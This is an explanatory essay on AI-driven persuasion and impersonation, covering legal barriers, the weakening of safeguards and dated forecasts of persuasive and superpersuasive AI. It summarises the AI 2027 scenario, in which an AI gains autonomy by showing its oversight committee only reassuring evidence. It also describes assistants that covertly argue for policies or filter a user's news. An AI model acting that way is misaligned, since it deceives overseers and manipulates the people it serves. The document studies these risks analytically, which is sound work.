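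A rule about consent won't deter a criminal who threatens a family with murder. Penalties for phone companies may achieve more, because these companies are easy to find and can block calls. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, applies the same idea to software. It protects people's voices against unauthorised copying and allows lawsuits against those who distribute tools made mainly for that purpose.

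Data protection law applies earlier, by limiting what an AI can learn about people. The EU and Britain require a lawful basis for using personal data, including voice recordings, and give people rights to see and delete it. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, and lets people sue. These laws should help least against persuasion by argument, since AI persuades strangers very well without personal data about them. They could do more against impersonation, because an impostor who knows little about the family is more likely to slip up in a long conversation. But Daniel can't delete his sister's videos, and deleting data now won't remove copies that others have already made.

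### Which barriers weaken as AI improves

Barriers that depend on someone noticing a mistake will weaken, because better voice clones have fewer audible flaws and better models make fewer mistakes about the family's past. Limits on data will also weaken, though more slowly, because a more capable AI can infer more from the same few posts. The human effort that such manipulation required used to protect people like Daniel, but that barrier has largely gone.

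The future effect of disclosure is harder to predict. If revealing an AI's purpose always halves its persuasive effect, an AI that becomes twice as persuasive will have the same effect with disclosure as it had before without it. People might instead grow warier as they see more such notices, or stop reading them. Protective AI will improve along with manipulative AI, but whether it keeps up depends on who can afford the better model and whether the two are independent of each other. Company rules become less effective whenever a model that anyone can download becomes as capable as the models those rules cover.

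A call-back doesn't become less reliable as voice imitation improves, because it doesn't depend on judging the voice. The same is true of a phrase that nobody has ever recorded, a second person's signature on a large payment, and a bank's delay. An AI can still persuade someone not to use these protections, for instance by convincing Daniel that his sister will be in danger if he hangs up. The strongest ones are therefore those he can't waive during a call.

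Even these measures work mainly against manipulation that relies on haste or a false identity. An assistant that Daniel has trusted for a year doesn't need to pretend to be anyone, and it can wait three days for the bank to release the money. To resist that kind of influence, he would need another source of advice that the assistant didn't choose for him and couldn't filter.

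## When such capability might arrive

Hardly anyone has predicted when an AI will be able to pick out one person, such as Daniel, and lead him to a decision he would otherwise refuse. Most forecasts concern related events, such as the arrival of superintelligence or the growth of fraud. Splitting the capability into five abilities helps show what these forecasts imply for Daniel, because some of the abilities already exist and others may never arrive.

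### Which abilities already exist

| Ability | Position in December 2026 | Dated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Out-persuading experts in typed conversation | Reached, with strangers and questions of policy | Guesses about what it would come before or after, but no date |
| A voice clone that passes for a real voice | Reached, for short clips of strangers | One from 2021, about realistic avatars in general |
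| Live impersonation of someone the listener knows | Tested only in a very small experiment that imitated scam calls | None, though forecasts of cybercrime losses are a rough substitute |
| Reliably changing a chosen person's high-stakes decision | Not shown | A related one from 2021, and a scenario set in 2027 |
| Superpersuasion | Not shown | None |

AI only recently became able to beat experts at persuasion in text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier systems could not match the rhetoric of the professional debaters they faced. In their own contest, which began in October 2025, the AI was far ahead, and they estimated that a new human persuader from any of the groups in their first two experiments would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the AI's average.

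"Reliably" in the fourth row means that the AI would have to succeed in most attempts on people chosen by someone else, whereas a fraudster can move on to easier victims. The AI would also have to reach those people. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to check identities more strictly as AI improves, which could keep a very persuasive AI away from its target.

The abilities needn't arrive in the order the table lists them. A criminal with a good voice clone doesn't need an AI that can beat debaters, and an AI that has earned people's trust over a long time might change many high-stakes decisions without coming close to superpersuasion.

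### A forecast from 2021

The most specific forecast is in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which Beth Barnes wrote in 2021, before founding METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Barnes described three possible kinds of persuasive AI precisely enough that someone could test for them:

- A companion bot has a persona tailored to one person. After some months, about half of the people who use one have formed an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would.
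- An assistant bot gives people reliable help with daily life. About half of its users come to trust it above their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter the news they read.
- An AI with "highly competent persuasion" talks to people who know that it may be lying and that it can fake videos and sources. About half of them still come away trusting it more than any other source of information, and go on doing so for at least a few days.

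The last of these comes close to superpersuasion, since someone who trusts an AI above everything else will accept much of what it says. It also suggests that, although persuasion fades, an AI doesn't need to change a belief permanently if it can persuade people to come back before the effect wears off.

Barnes gave reasons to think that such systems might be possible within five to ten years, or between 2026 and 2031. The underlying technology, including lifelike avatars and fluent conversation, would probably be well developed after five years and very hard to tell from the real thing after ten. Training data would also be cheap. At $20 an hour, with six ten-minute chats in each hour, a company with $100 million could buy

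($100 million / $20) × 6 = 30 million conversations.

That is over 500 times the 56,283 conversations that *Levers* used to train a model to predict persuasive replies. More data of this kind might make an AI more persuasive, but nobody has yet published an attempt at close to the scale Barnes had in mind.

As reasons for doubt, Barnes mentioned the evolutionary argument that people should be hard to manipulate, the failure of the CIA's MKUltra research programme on mind control, and the fact that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. But Barnes thought that human persuaders were held back mainly by a lack of time for each person, and an AI doesn't have that problem.

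Barnes then estimated the chance that each system would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over months, which would include doing most of a chief executive's job. The estimates, which Barnes called "very made-up numbers", were 30% for the companion, 30% for the assistant and 15% for highly competent persuasion. They depend on when each system arrives relative to strategic planning, though people sometimes read them as the odds that persuasive AI will ever exist. Someone could give highly competent persuasion 15% because they think it is nearly impossible, or because they expect strategic planning to follow within a year.

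Five years later, the forecast about technology looks good and, for voices, too cautious. In 2025, six years before Barnes's later date, listeners could barely tell some voice clones from recordings of real people. The evidence on the three systems is less favourable to the forecast. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants showed signs of dependency. That is well short of half, and dependency doesn't imply that the AI influenced their opinions as a partner would. An assistant that secretly argued for a policy over eight weeks barely changed its users' views. When people read a chatbot's secret instructions to persuade them, their views still moved by 6 points, but that is a long way from trusting it above all other sources. None of this refutes the forecast, because Barnes's period runs to 2031. Nobody has run the test for highly competent persuasion, although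 it would be fairly easy.

### Whether persuasion would come early or late

In October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion "well before" it surpassed them in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post. Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News as a warning, in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, but Altman gave no date or argument in the post.

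Altman's prediction is partly true by definition, because an AI that exceeds people at nearly everything will almost certainly exceed them at persuasion too. The uncertain part is his claim that superhuman persuasion will arrive "well before" superhuman general intelligence. So far he seems to have been right about typed conversation, where AI has beaten expert persuaders but does not yet exceed people at nearly everything. The length of the gap depends on when superhuman general intelligence arrives.

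Some participants in the forum debate expected superhuman persuasion to come late, long after AI had surpassed people in mathematics. They argued that evolution should have made humans very good at persuasion, because persuading others has always helped them survive and have children, while being good at mathematics brought no comparable advantage. Mathematics also gives an AI quick and certain feedback, because a computer can check a proof, while it may take months to find out whether someone has really changed their mind.

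AI achieved superhuman persuasion in text at about the same time as superhuman results in mathematics, or slightly earlier. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists some of the mathematical results from 2026. AI proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, in a form that software can check. Both results are superhuman by any ordinary standard, but AI was already beating elite debaters in the experiments that began in October 2025.

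The argument holds up better as a prediction about how far AI would surpass humans. AI has now done things in mathematics that no human had managed, but its lead over coached debaters in persuasion was modest and disappeared when it had to write at human speed. No experiment has shown an AI getting something from a listener that a gifted human never could. Those who expected persuasion to come late may have been thinking of the hold a cult leader has over followers, rather than better results from 15 minutes of typing, in which case their prediction is still unresolved.

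### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of very rapid AI progress with specific dates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In the scenario, an AI can do the work of the best human coders in March 2027 and that of the best AI researchers in August, and superintelligence arrives in December.

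The chapter "Superhuman Politicking" is dated November 2027. By then Agent-5, the company's newest system, has read internal messages and emails and is better at office politics than any group of people. It wants more autonomy from the committee that oversees it, so it learns what evidence would reassure the members and what would alarm them. It gives them the reassuring evidence and makes sure they never see the rest. "Superhuman Politicking" acknowledges that this isn't very hard, since the committee had already decided months earlier that the AI was probably safe. By December, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, and losing it would feel to them like losing a best friend.

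*AI 2027* describes an AI influencing particular people who can't be swapped for easier targets. It explicitly does not claim that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything, and it leaves open whether one could persuade a typical person through text to betray their country. It says the plot would still work if its AI, Agent-5, were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The scenario therefore forecasts superhuman persuasion combined with trust and access, and it gives no date for superpersuasion.

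In the story, AI becomes skilled at politicking in November 2027 because a very capable general system arrives then. This date also doesn't come from any trend in persuasion. It rests on an estimate of when AI would be able to do all of a company's coding, based mainly on the length of software tasks that AI could complete, and an estimate of how fast AI would speed up its own development from there. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people also shaped the story.

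The writers have changed their dates several times. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 they moved that forecast back by about a year and a half. They have since focused on a similar milestone, the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the forecasts slightly earlier again.

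The August update also found that reality was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. A crude calculation applies this to the chapter on politicking, which is set 31 months after publication:

- at 90% of the pace, 31 / 0.9 ≈ 34 months, or February 2028
- at 70% of the pace, 31 / 0.7 ≈ 44 months, or December 2028.

These dates are much less certain than they look. The calculation assumes one pace throughout, but the later part of the scenario depends on AI research speeding itself up, which has only just begun. The forecasters' own dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down. The forecasters also disagree with each other. One of the three behind the August update gives the automated coder only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, and Agent-5 would have to come later still.

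### Forecasts of companionship and cybercrime

Surveys of experts offer a broader range of opinion than one team's scenario. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 specialists from industry, universities and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public answer the same questions. Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that AI will outdo trained humans at persuading people against their interests, is a co-author of the paper.

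The panel has not published a forecast of when any of the five abilities will arrive, but two of its forecasts are useful substitutes. In 2025, the median expert predicted that 15% of adults would use AI daily for companionship, emotional support or something similar by 2030, up from about 6%, and that 30% would do so by 2040. In the *AI 2027* scenario, 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend by July 2027.

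These numbers matter if an AI gains influence through long trust, because they suggest how likely someone like Daniel, chosen for reasons unrelated to AI, is to be close to one already. If the panel is right, the chance will be roughly one in seven in 2030 and nearly one in three in 2040. The forecast does not cover how much such an AI could get him to do.

The other substitute is the money that Americans report losing to cybercrime, which was nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's predictions from May and June 2026.

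| AI progress up to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 would reach $93 billion or more if AI progressed rapidly. Many expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to be a main cause of the increase.

Under these forecasts, losses would grow more slowly than they have recently. They doubled from $10.3 billion between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year. The forecast for slow AI progress implies growth of about 14% a year, and the one for rapid progress about 22%. The median expert therefore doesn't seem to expect cloned voices or persuasive chatbots to cause explosive growth in fraud, even if AI improves very quickly.

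The figures also cover every kind of cybercrime that people report to the FBI, including hacking and fraud that uses no AI. The $893 million that Americans lost to AI-related scams in 2025 was about 4% of that year's total. Even the $24 billion difference between the two forecasts for 2031 can't all be due to impersonation, because faster AI progress would also help hackers.

Combining the two forecasts would require a probability for each kind of progress, and the panel's early figure is hard to interpret. The institute had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It revised its report, and the post *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out a problem with the question. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, which isn't the same as asking how likely rapid progress is.

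### When forecasters expect human-level AI and superintelligence

The same panel has given dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. Under the panel's definition, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. Those occupations include telephone sales and fundraising, so an AI that met the definition would be better than most professional persuaders at nearly all of their work. That would go well beyond winning typed debates, but it still wouldn't be superpersuasion.

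In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters chose 2047. News reports could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the year applies only if AGI arrives this century. Taking the 20% chance that it doesn't into account, the chance by 2050 is about

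0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and the even-odds date falls in the late 2050s.

The panel has tended to underestimate AI, at least on technical tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted AI would solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before that survey ended. It would therefore be reasonable to move the panel's dates for AGI somewhat earlier, but it is hard to know by how much, because success on programming tests doesn't show that AI will soon do every office job.

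Forecasts in older surveys depended heavily on how the question was worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same event, but the forecast date was 2116, 69 years later than for the first question.

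Individual forecasters change their minds too. FutureSearch (2026) followed a group of well-known forecasters and found that most of those who revised their dates for AGI during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Estimates that can reverse direction within months are a poor basis for a precise date, although the agreement among the 2026 revisions is some evidence that progress has been faster than expected.

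Google DeepMind's report goes beyond AGI to superintelligence, which it defines as a system that could reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years. Clark quotes its statement that reaching superintelligence "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". This is weaker than a forecast, because people who put the chance anywhere from 10% to 90% could agree with it.

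### Why a date for superintelligence is not a date for superpersuasion

Even if we knew when superintelligence would arrive, we still wouldn't know when an AI could persuade almost anyone. Genewein and colleagues emphasise that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and that nobody can say today what exactly it could do. Theory is little help, because although some problems are provably too hard to solve perfectly, a good approximation is often enough. Computers can beat everyone at chess, for example, without playing perfectly. A persuader doesn't need a perfect model of Daniel either, and no theorem about computation can establish whether an imperfect one would be enough.

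Leaving aside the possibility that superpersuasion comes first, the forecast has two parts:

chance of superpersuasion by 2040 = chance of superintelligence by 2040 × chance that a superintelligence would be capable of superpersuasion.

Suppose two people both give superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. One accepts the argument that an AI could combine the skills of every good persuader and rehearse on an accurate simulation of its target, and so gives a 90% chance that a superintelligence would be capable of superpersuasion. The other thinks persuasion has a low upper limit and puts that chance at 5%. Their forecasts for superpersuasion by 2040 are then 45% and 2.5%. If news of faster progress leads both to raise the chance of superintelligence to 80%, the sceptic's forecast rises only to 4%. The surveys provide estimates of the first probability but include no question about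 the second, which accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

An alternative is to ignore superintelligence and extend the trend in persuasion itself. In the *Levers* experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If the gain continued at that rate, and better algorithms helped as much as extra chips, an AI that moved people by 13.9 points in 2026 would move them by 30 after

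(30 − 13.9) / 1.6 ≈ 10 years.

Even a 30-point average shift in opinion after one conversation wouldn't mean that most people would give up their savings. The trend is also a weak guide to when AI might reach that level. A change in post-training added 3.5 points to GPT-4o's persuasive effect in seven months, much more than the trend predicts. But people's limited capacity to take in facts could make the gains level off well before 30 points.

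Some kinds of influence would also take time after the necessary AI existed. Barnes expected companions and assistants to need several years to spread and have an effect, and so thought they would matter mainly if AI progress was fairly slow. An AI that has to earn Daniel's trust through a year of good advice can't use that trust any sooner, however intelligent it is. A superintelligence that arrived suddenly might have to rely at first on argument, bribery or voice imitation. But if people had already trusted their assistants for years, a more capable model could take over one of those relationships in a single software update.
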